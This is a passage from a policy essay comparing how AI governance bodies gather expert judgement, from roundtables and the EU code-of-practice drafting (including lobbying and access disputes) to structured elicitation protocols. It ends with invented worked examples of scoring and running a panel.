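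### AI Singapore's narrower question

The research programme AI Singapore began its roundtable series by complaining that a few voices, mainly from the United States and Europe, dominate discussion of responsible AI, and that the discussion rarely gets beyond general principles. It therefore invited people from industry, government and academia, especially in Southeast Asia, to discuss how to divide responsibility for AI systems between the companies that develop them and those that deploy them. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* summarises the first meeting.

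Because the question was narrow, participants shared practical knowledge. Banks, for example, negotiate specific terms with AI developers because regulators hold the banks directly liable for failures and biases. Where the rules are vague, deployers may demand more information than they need from developers. Participants also went beyond the question, pointing out that users, who write the prompts, bear some responsibility. A fixed questionnaire about developers and deployers would have missed this.

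Participants reasoned largely by analogy. If a developer is like a supplier of raw materials, it bears little liability for what others make from them. If it is like a manufacturer of components, it bears more, and if it is like a university, it isn't responsible for what its graduates do. Norhashim describes these analogies but doesn't record how many participants favoured each, although the choice does much to determine who pays when something goes wrong.

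The summary also mixes forecasts with preferences. In one place it describes near-term regulation as "likely" to focus on particular sectors, and in another it describes the same approach as "recommended". Readers can't tell whether participants expected governments to regulate by sector, wanted them to, or both.

### The risk-modelling workshop

Discussion is well suited to identifying what remains unknown. Jackson and colleagues used their workshop with 22 experts to sort the open problems in AI risk modelling by whether they were caused by missing data, conceptual disagreement or weak institutions. This helps funders, because collecting more data won't settle a conceptual disagreement.

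One of these problems affects cyberattack models that multiply several factors together. Most current models treat the factors as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. As with the ice sheets, ignoring such links understates the chance of the worst outcomes. However, a model with five factors has ten pairs to check for links, and one with ten factors has 45, so the participants were wary of adding detail that the data can't support.

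They also noted that a model covers only a few of the ways harm could happen, so its total may be a lower bound. Such a total can help a government compare two safeguards, but it is a weak basis for declaring a system safe. Points like these don't need averaging, because one person can raise a problem and the others can check the reasoning.

The organisers had a stake in the subject, since they were comparing two leading proposals for modelling AI risk and had, between them, helped write both. Critics of quantitative modelling might have listed different questions, starting with whether to build such models at all.

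### The OECD's scored discussion

According to the OECD, its staff wrote a survey for its Expert Group on AI Futures based on research and earlier discussions, with feedback from the group's members. The survey had 131 items, made up of 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions. From August 2023, members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded governments could achieve if they had the political will. They discussed the early results in two online sessions that September.

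The staff also calculated how much the scores for each item varied, which shows sharp disagreements that an average would hide. Members asked the OECD to explore these disagreements further and suggested surveying everyone again later to see who had changed their minds.

The discussion clarified what the scores meant. Members warned that readers might take a low actionability score to mean that a risk was unimportant, when it meant only that governments would find it hard to reduce. The label "not worth it" was also changed to "not high priority". An email survey would probably have kept the misleading label.

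The importance score is flawed because the instructions told members to weigh an impact's size and probability together. A 50% chance of 20,000 deaths and a 1% chance of a million deaths both come to 10,000 expected deaths, so both could earn the same score. Nobody can check such a score against events. The OECD then built its scenarios from the most important fifth of the items, keeping only those in the top half for actionability. The actionability cutoff leaves out grave risks that governments don't yet know how to handle, which may be the ones that most need study.

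The participant list has 37 names. By a rough count, five worked for the OECD, five for governments or other public authorities, and three for large companies (Decathlon, IBM and Intel). Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and campaign groups. None worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the group was less exposed to pressure from those companies but also had less access to what they knew. Nobody represented an institution in Africa or Latin America.

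### Countries outside the main discussions

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was meant to be more inclusive. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session on safe AI, a co-chair said that 170 countries were present, and the moderator of the first panel allowed each speaker three minutes. The session lasted about 175 minutes, enough for at most 58 speeches of that length, so about two-thirds of the countries could not have spoken even without introductions or panels.

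The other co-chair, from Costa Rica, cited a preliminary scientific assessment that found 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, were not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. That equals about three-fifths of the UN's membership. She argued that their absence affects the evidence as well as the fairness of the discussions. Institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks are measured. Models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text, so a meeting without speakers of those languages may overlook the problem.

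Structured methods don't solve this by themselves. The 272-expert Delphi panel on AI risks had only two members from Africa.

Even a three-minute speech can be useful. A representative of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said the company had tried to use AI to match requirements across different countries' rules and found it hard. "Transparency", for instance, meant explaining a model's behaviour in an international standard, but keeping evidence and system logs under the EU's AI Act. Because the session was public rather than held under the Chatham House Rule, readers know that this account came from a company that would save money if the rules were easier to match.

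### Drafting the EU's code of practice

Of these processes, the EU's had by far the most direct effect on policy. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's AI Office invited applications to take part in July 2024 and held an opening meeting that September with nearly 1,000 participants. The office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text, and participants commented on each draft in meetings or in writing.

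The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They also ran interactive polls of participants. They published a third draft in March 2025 and the final code on July 10, 2025. The Commission and a board of member states accepted the code as an adequate tool for complying with the law, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

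Participation fell as the drafting went on. A researcher's request for documents, published on the website AsktheEU, gives approximate counts of comments on the second and third drafts. Replies to the general form fell from 229 to 158, and replies to the form for the working group on risk assessment fell from 150 to 107, about 30% each. Participants had 27 days, over Christmas, to comment on the second draft and 19 days for the third. The short deadlines may have put people off, but some may have stopped commenting because they were satisfied or had given up on changing anything.

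According to the published accounts, none of the six processes asked participants for probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them.

| Process | Record of disagreement | Direct result |
|---|---|---|
| Athens Roundtable, session on incidents | Opposing views, without counts | Recommendations to governments, companies and others |
| AI Singapore roundtable | Opposing views, without counts | Recommendations for each stage of AI development |
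| Risk-modelling workshop | Points of agreement and open questions, without counts | A research agenda |
| OECD expert group | Spread of scores for each item, and opposing views | Scenarios for the next meeting and two planned reports |
| UN dialogue, session on safe AI | Public speeches | Proposals for work before the 2027 dialogue |
| EU code of practice | Written comments on each draft | A code that companies can use to show compliance |

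### Unequal access to the EU drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by two campaign groups, draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. It reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, and that companies that make AI models had special workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list for these workshops, which implies that the list had just over 30 companies, or about 8% of the approved organisations.

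Other stakeholders did heavily outnumber model developers, as Google had complained to the Commission, but the developers had much better access. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Industry would therefore look weak in this process if measured by attendance, but strong if measured by time with the chairs.

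The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). But by its own account, it invited providers to dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings, because the code was mainly addressed to them. The chairs did not plan extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models until the last drafting round (European Commission, 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*). One campaigner told the investigators that by then the organisers would accept only minor changes.

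Both sides' documents support the claim that access differed, so the dispute is over whether the difference was justified. There is a reasonable case that it was, because the companies know how their models work, they would have to carry out the measures, and a voluntary code that none of them signed would achieve little. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

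That case is weaker if other participants couldn't see what the companies had said. The Commission promised in December 2024 to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants. The investigators' sources said it had not done so. A year later, the researcher on AsktheEU was still asking for minutes and a list of participants, and the Commission asked him to limit his request to 15 documents.

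Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups accused the organisers of giving US technology companies privileged access, while others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily. An organisation with one or two people working on AI can't prepare for four working groups as well as a company with a large policy team, even when both are invited.

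### Documented and inferred influence

The best evidence that lobbying affected the code concerns discrimination. The second draft divided risks into "systemic" ones, which companies had to assess, and others that they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft sent EU member states papers arguing, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the optional group, and the third draft moved it there.

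The request, the matching words and the change are documented, but the cause of the change is inferred. The chairs may have found the argument sound, heard it from other participants, or responded to the Commission's new emphasis on lighter regulation. The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, which is a reason to count their two papers as one opinion. It doesn't show how much weight the chairs gave to either paper.

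It is also unclear whether the consultants were impartial. The Commission had hired Wavestone, Intellera and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting. Wavestone received a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in 2024, Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services, and the think tank's corporate members included the largest technology companies. Unnamed insiders said that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. If so, industry could have influenced the drafting through them without participants seeing it. Campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Nobody has published a comparison of the original comments with the summaries,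 which could show whether the consultants favoured anyone.

Campaign groups sometimes infer influence from access alone. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) used lobbying records to show that technology companies had disproportionate access during negotiations on the AI Act, and concluded that this access largely succeeded in keeping out requirements for the most general AI models. The records are good evidence of access, but the conclusion also needs evidence that legislators would have decided differently without the meetings.

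### Interviews and public comments

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. A company that persuades a government to do something sensible therefore doesn't meet the definition. The researchers interviewed experts in government, universities and civil society in early 2024, mostly in the United States, and recruited nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

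| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviewed experts named agenda-setting most often as a channel of industry influence. This matters for roundtables because the organiser usually sets the agenda before anyone arrives. However, the ranking is based on counts of opinions, and some answers may have been prompted by a table of possible channels that the interviewer showed the experts before asking which mattered most. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many were worried about how much influence it had.

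The interviewed experts also disagreed about the public interest, which the definition of regulatory capture depends on. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than half of the interviews. Beneficial use came next, in seven interviews. The same weak rule could look like a success to an expert who cares most about competitiveness and like capture to one who cares most about fairness.

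Companies' written submissions are another way to study their influence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies. They wanted to see whether companies were swamping regulators with technical material, a tactic known as information capture. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators this way.

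Their result doesn't rule out influence by other routes. A company can make its case in a private meeting, or rely on knowledge of its own systems that it has no reason to cite. The study also covers only what commenters supplied, not how officials used it. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, and other work that found businesses had disproportionate influence over final rules. The sample leaves out most of the public, because the researchers removed more than 10,000 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals.

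Even complete minutes and correspondence would not show what a different process would have advised. Nobody ran a second Athens session with another 36 experts, and in the malware workshop two groups with the same instructions ended up more than 30 percentage points apart. To test whether the provider workshops changed the EU code, the Commission would have needed several groups of chairs working from the same written comments, some with access to the workshops and some without. If the groups without access had also made discrimination an optional risk, the campaigners' best example would be much weaker evidence that the workshops changed the code.

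## A procedure for AI governance bodies

Most policy decisions need something from both a roundtable and a structured elicitation, so an AI governance body can use both, but it has to decide which method will answer which question before it sends out invitations. Two regulators outside AI have published detailed rules for using expert judgement. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, published *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* in 2014. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* in 2018, which covers expert studies of earthquake hazards at nuclear plants and other critical sites. SSHAC is the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which wrote the original version in 1997.

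### Sorting the questions

Suppose a ministry is considering a rule that developers must test new AI models for their ability to help with cyberattacks. The decision involves several questions. One is a matter of fact, and a panel should use a structured protocol to estimate how many successful attacks the tests would prevent over two years. Another is a value choice about how much delay to useful products people should accept in return. A third requires practical knowledge of whether a company with fifteen employees could run the tests, and the quickest way to find out is to invite several such companies to a roundtable.

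The sorting will never separate facts from values perfectly. Hanea and colleagues accept that the two are often entangled, and recommend keeping them apart as far as possible. Even choosing to count attacks instead of harmed patients involves a value judgement, so the ministry should publish its draft questions and let people object before the elicitation begins.

In EU food policy, the separation is partly institutional. EFSA assesses the risks, and the European Commission is mainly responsible for deciding what to do about them. A small AI office can't split into two bodies, but it can hold separate sessions, keep separate records and ask its panel for estimates without recommendations.

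Value choices need a process that is both open and representative, but these goals can conflict. If anyone can comment, organisations with policy staff will have an advantage. A panel of randomly chosen residents is more representative, but it leaves out some people the rule would directly affect. A body can use open comments to collect the arguments and a randomly chosen panel to weigh them. The residents should also say what estimate would justify the rule before they see the experts' estimates, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to fit the result.

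In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council argued that analysis and deliberation should inform each other throughout the process, instead of experts presenting a finished analysis to the public. In the ministry's case, residents might say that they care less about the number of attacks than about how long hospitals stay closed afterwards, and the panel would then need a new question.

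One objection to elicitation is that it loses legitimacy by replacing a room full of stakeholders with a few specialists. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues saw a trade-off, since broad participation can make a process more legitimate but also makes consensus harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. Sorting the questions reduces this conflict, because the broad group doesn't have to agree on a probability and the small panel doesn't have to represent the public. The objection still holds if officials treat the panel's number as the decision.

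### What AI law requires

Several laws and codes already require AI developers to assess risks without telling them how. According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's code of practice calls on companies with the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks and model how they could arise using "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define these methods, and specialists don't agree on what they are. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. It defines how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not what probability of that harm is unacceptable. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks for severe harms and report critical incidents.

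Aviation law is more exact. Murray and colleagues cite a US requirement that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI regulators can't yet set a limit like this because they have no comparable record of failures. They could still specify the method, including the questions a panel must answer, who may sit on it and what it must publish. Without such rules, a developer could present the opinions of a few of its own employees as a risk assessment.

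Several existing bodies could commission panels. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office seems best placed, because it organised the drafting of the code. It could have one panel answer the same questions about every company's models, so that the results would be comparable and companies could not choose the experts who judge them. The OECD has already tried eliciting judgements about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* could publish a panel's estimates beside its review of the research, much as the IPCC did with the ice sheet elicitation. National bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could ask panels what their test results imply about real harm.

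Some workshop participants thought developers should build the basic risk models and outside evaluators should check or challenge them. Participants also warned against letting one organisation both provide services to a developer and audit it. An institute that has helped a company design a safeguard therefore shouldn't run the panel that estimates whether the safeguard works.

### Start with a roundtable

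The first meeting should produce a list of scenarios and objections instead of a conclusion. Participants describe how harm could occur, what the draft questions leave out and what evidence the panel should see. Discussion suits this task because one person's objection can improve a question even if nobody else had thought of it.

The NRC's more demanding studies include two workshops before the experts finish their preliminary models. At the first, specialists identify the most important issues and the available data. At the second, supporters of rival models defend them in front of the people who will make the assessment. These rules grew out of two major studies in the 1980s that used expert judgement to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States and produced significantly different results.

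The NRC distinguishes between proponents, who argue for a particular model, and evaluators, who must consider all the models impartially. AI bodies should copy this distinction. A company's engineers could present their test results and answer difficult questions as proponents, while people with less at stake make the estimates. The panel would then learn what the company knows without letting it decide the estimates. Under the NRC's rules, a possible conflict of interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, but best practice is to document it. Documenting conflicts is a useful fallback for AI bodies, because a strict ban might exclude too many specialists.

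The organisation that pays for the study also has an interest in its result. The NRC lets this sponsor specify the schedule and the products it needs, and attend workshops as an observer, but expects it not to intervene otherwise once the work has begun. EFSA divides the work among three groups, whose membership may overlap: a working group defines the problem, a steering group chooses the questions, experts and protocol, and an elicitation group collects the answers. Keeping the steering group separate lets the working group evaluate the results independently. An AI ministry could separate these roles by having one unit request the estimates and another unit, or a university, run the panel.

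### Choosing what to ask

Critics can reasonably object that too few people understand both AI and a particular danger. An organiser should therefore save the panel's time for the quantities that matter most. EFSA recommends a "minimal assessment" to identify these quantities. The working group roughly estimates every quantity in its model and gives each a margin of error that it is at least two-thirds confident contains the true value. It then moves one quantity at a time to each end of its margin and sees how much the total changes.

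The table applies this to a simple model of yearly damage from one kind of cyberattack, with invented numbers. The best estimates give a total of $100 million.

| Quantity | Rough estimate | Margin | Total at the low end | Total at the high end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | ±50 | $50m | $150m | $100m |
| Attempts per group | 10 | ±2 | $80m | $120m | $40m |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | ±1 point | $80m | $120m | $40m |
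| Damage per success | $2m | ±$1.5m | $25m | $175m | $150m |

If the panel has time for only two questions, it should estimate the damage per success and the number of groups. EFSA warns against guessing which quantities matter, because their importance depends on both their role in the model and their uncertainty. It also rules out relying on rough estimates for every quantity. If nobody elicits at least the most important ones, the panel should state in its report that its conclusions may not be robust.

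Recruitment is likely to be slow. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe an OECD project that asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people. Of the 170 experts approached, 18 completed the survey. Payment helped, as more than half of the people offered €800 finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report. Each group had only eleven members, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

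The project also found that a smaller group's combined results were similar to a larger group's, so a panel of about ten is a reasonable target. If an organiser can find only three or four suitable people, asking each of them twice will recover some of the lost accuracy. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which averaging two estimates from the same person improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when people considered why their first answer might be wrong. Averaging two people's estimates improved it by 7 points.

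### Two private estimates and a formula

The panel should follow the sequence of the IDEA protocol. Experts make private estimates, hold a facilitated discussion and then make second private estimates, which a formula combines. Before they discuss the estimates, each expert should share facts that others may not know, because groups in the hidden-profile experiments did better when they exchanged facts before preferences.

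Experts should give their second estimates before they leave the meeting. After its survey, the OECD team held a three-hour online discussion and then invited participants to revise their answers. Nobody did, although several had said in the discussion that they would change their judgements. The team had to supplement the numbers with its own interpretation of the discussion, which gave it some of the discretion that the writer of a roundtable summary has.

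A governance body with a budget for twenty experts will learn more from two panels of ten than from one panel of twenty, because the two panels may disagree as much as the two groups in the malware workshop did.

The organiser should also not show the panel early calculations of total risk. The NRC worries that experts will anchor on such figures, or adjust their models to reach a familiar result. It suggests presenting early results on a relative scale, so that experts can see which assumptions matter but not the actual level of hazard. An AI panel could likewise learn that one assumption doubles the total without learning the total.

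An expert who wants a rule to pass may exaggerate the risk. If one of ten experts believes the chance is 30% but writes 90%, the average rises by six points. Three experts doing the same would raise it by 18. Publishing the median beside the average and breaking down the estimates by type of employer both make this easier to notice. Scoring the estimates later gives experts a reason to be honest, but only on questions answered fairly soon.

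Publishing each expert's score might make their answers less accurate. Wintle and colleagues report that judging people on outcomes can have this effect, while people who must justify how they reached a judgement tend to process information better. A sensible compromise is to publish the panel's score and every expert's anonymous reasons, and send experts their individual scores privately. EFSA already gives each expert a confidential record of their own contribution.

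Unless the organiser has at least ten good seed questions, the body should take an equally weighted average of the experts' probabilities. With ten or more, it can also publish a performance-weighted result. EFSA gives instructions for the Sheffield method, Cooke's method and Delphi, and leaves the choice to the steering group. The body should announce its formula before the first answer arrives.

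An AI body should depart from the NRC's practice on one point, the exclusion of views considered indefensible. The NRC tells evaluators to leave out interpretations they consider indefensible instead of giving them a small weight. Evaluators must document why they excluded a model, and independent reviewers check their reasons. On AI risk, experts disagree so much about which views are indefensible that anyone with the power to remove views could steer the result even with these checks. The organiser should remove an estimate only if the expert misread the question, and should say so in the report.

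### Publishing the spread and setting a scoring date

EFSA requires a report of the results and a technical document with enough detail for the public to review the study. The NRC wants an outside reviewer to be able to reproduce the calculations. It also appoints an independent panel that follows the study as it proceeds, questions the preliminary models and must send a closure letter at the end. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the right range of possibilities. Confidence in such a study, as in estimates of AI catastrophes, therefore has to come from the process and the reviewers.

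A body can publish the lowest and highest estimates, the average and the reasons, then say whether the decision would change anywhere in that range. This answers perhaps the most common objection to these numbers, which is that a figure like "27%" seems more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. Replacing the figure with "unlikely" is a worse answer because it leaves readers to guess the number. In draft guidance, EFSA told its assessors to state what range of outcomes is possible and how probable they are.

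The ranking of the options is sometimes more reliable than the figures. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree about yearly damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. A ministry with a fixed budget may need only the ranking. When the reasons could help an attacker, participants in their workshop supported publishing the general findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies.

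The report should also set a date for comparing the estimates with events. Because a catastrophe may never happen, the panel can also estimate earlier steps that could lead to it, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task in a planned trial. Bad scores on these questions are a reason to trust the catastrophe estimate less, though good scores don't prove it right.

A date alone is not enough when the technology changes quickly. Participants in the workshop generally thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much stronger model or a new kind of attack, should trigger updates. The organiser can list the assumptions behind each estimate and assign someone to check them. The NRC treats every hazard study as a snapshot and sets out how to decide whether new findings require a revision.

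### An example with ten experts

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether an email filter would halve account break-ins at hospitals. The filter blocks phishing emails, including those written with AI. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The ministry could require the filter everywhere in 2028, or first run a trial in which 100 randomly chosen hospitals use it and 100 others don't. A panel of residents has said a national requirement would be worth its cost only if the filter had at least a 50% chance of halving break-ins. The ministry therefore asks ten experts, "If the trial takes place, what is the chance that hospitals with the filter will report at most half as many break-ins during 2028 as hospitals without it?"

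| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 35% | 20% |
| 6 | 40% | 25% |
| 7 | 60% | 25% |
| 8 | 70% | 30% |
| 9 | 75% | 35% |
| 10 | 85% | 80% |
| Average | 47% | 27% |
| Median | 37.5% | 22.5% |

Experts 7 to 10 had read about a test in which the filter stopped 70% of phishing emails. In the discussion, Expert 3, who manages security at a hospital, explained that about 40% of break-ins there begin with passwords stolen elsewhere, which an email filter can't stop. If the same is true of other hospitals, the filter would prevent about 70% of the remaining 60%, or 42% of all break-ins. To halve the number of break-ins, it would have to stop about 83% of phishing emails.

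Most of the experts lower their estimates. Expert 10 barely changes theirs, arguing that hospitals will retrain their staff when they install the filter, and that this training would also reduce the other break-ins. The report includes this argument, and the ministry can check it by asking the suppliers what training they provide. The ministry chooses the trial, and its decision doesn't depend on whether Expert 10 is right, because the average would be 21% without that expert.

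The example also shows a weakness in the question, because a 42% reduction would count as a failure even though it might be well worth the money. The panel should therefore estimate the percentage reduction too, with a lowest and highest plausible value. The residents can then say what they would pay for a reduction of 30% or 40%.

Suppose that in early 2029 the hospitals without the filter have reported 110 break-ins and those with it 66. The reduction is 40%, so the event did not happen. The panel's second average gets a Brier score of 0.07 (lower is better), compared with 0.22 for its first average and 0.64 for Expert 10. One question is little evidence of Expert 10's ability, but after twenty such questions the ministry would have a useful record. If it had required the filter everywhere, there would have been no hospitals without it for comparison. A body that goes ahead with a safeguard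 can keep a comparison group by introducing it in stages, in random order.

### Time and money

The guide to the IDEA protocol allows one to about five and a half months for preparing an elicitation and collecting the answers. EFSA's guidance gives a hypothetical case, with a four-month deadline, about a newly detected bacterium in imported food. Five people steer the project: a specialist on the bacterium, a staff member trained in elicitation, two administrators and the person who runs the sessions.

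At the OECD's rate of €800 each, ten experts would cost €8,000. This excludes the staff and the facilitator, who probably cost more. Baret and colleagues don't give a total, but they found the work more expensive and time-consuming than they had expected. The project team had hoped to repeat its assessments every few years, but concluded that even a small group would be hard to keep engaged.

The OECD then made benchmark results its main source, which was reasonable because it was asking what AI could already do. Benchmarks are less suitable for a ministry that wants to know how much harm a capability will cause, because none measures that directly. The ministry can still learn from the OECD's costs, and should use its panel only where direct measurements are missing.

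The NRC adjusts the size of a study to the stakes, using four levels. The simplest has about two assessors and two reviewers. The third has two teams of more than five assessors each and a review panel of four to seven. The NRC gives no cost figures, but says the largest increase comes between the second and third levels. It would expect a conventional building to need only a simple study, and a new nuclear plant in a complicated earthquake zone to justify an elaborate one. By the same reasoning, a rule on releasing models that could help make biological weapons may need two teams and a review panel, but guidance on labelling AI-generated images doesn't.

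Speed is a serious objection, because several new AI models may appear during a four-month study. A body can keep a standing panel of perhaps twenty people who are already trained and have agreed their terms, and call on ten at a time. Most of the preparation would then be done before an urgent question arose. The panel can also make conditional estimates in advance, such as the risk if a model passes a particular test, which officials can use on the day it passes. Replacements will need training as members leave. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) describes the courses in the method that EFSA was still paying for ten years after its guidance appeared.

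### A two-hour version

Many officials will have neither four months nor a trained facilitator. They can still improve an ordinary meeting of about twelve people at almost no cost if they limit it to two or three questions. Before the meeting, the organiser defines each question by an event, a threshold and a date, and words it neutrally. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which people judged probabilities more accurately when the question mentioned both possibilities, such as having a virus and not having it.

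The two hours could run as follows:

1. Everyone declares their interests, including employers, funding and public positions (5 minutes).
2. Everyone writes down their estimates and reasons, and hands them in without names (15 minutes).
3. In an order drawn by lot, each person has two minutes to present evidence that others may not know, without giving an estimate (24 minutes).
4. The chair shows all the estimates, and the group discusses why the highest and lowest might be right (45 minutes).
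5. Everyone writes a second estimate (10 minutes).
6. Anyone who disagrees with the group writes a short dissent, and the chair reads out the averages and the dissents (15 minutes).

This leaves six minutes for delays. The written answers matter most, because without them nobody can tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. The random order stops the most senior person from always setting the direction, although early speakers will still have some influence on later ones. Declaring interests helps participants question one another's arguments and lets the organiser see when three similar opinions come from people with the same funder.

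The chair should say at the start that the group doesn't need to agree. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, some groups first made a poster together and others first debated a tax law. Every group then chose between job candidates, with each member given only part of the information. Before the discussion, 11% of people in both kinds of group preferred the best candidate. Afterwards, 67% of the debate groups chose the best candidate, compared with 22% of the poster groups. If nobody at a policy meeting disagrees, the chair can ask one person to argue against the group's view. A review of five studies found that appointing a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on expert advice alone.

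The summary should give the average, lowest and highest estimates, and the number of participants on each side of any important threshold. "Nine of twelve put the chance below 20%" is about as short as "participants were broadly sceptical", and someone can check it later. The organiser should print dissents in the dissenters' own words, because the summary writer might soften them in a paraphrase.

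A two-hour meeting can't replace a full panel. It has no seed questions or outside reviewers, and participants can't look anything up between their two estimates. EFSA accepts rough estimates for the less important parts of a risk model but not for all of it, and a ministry could apply a similar limit. It could use the short meeting when choosing which risks to investigate or setting a rule it can easily reverse, and commission a full panel before a decision that would be hard to undo.
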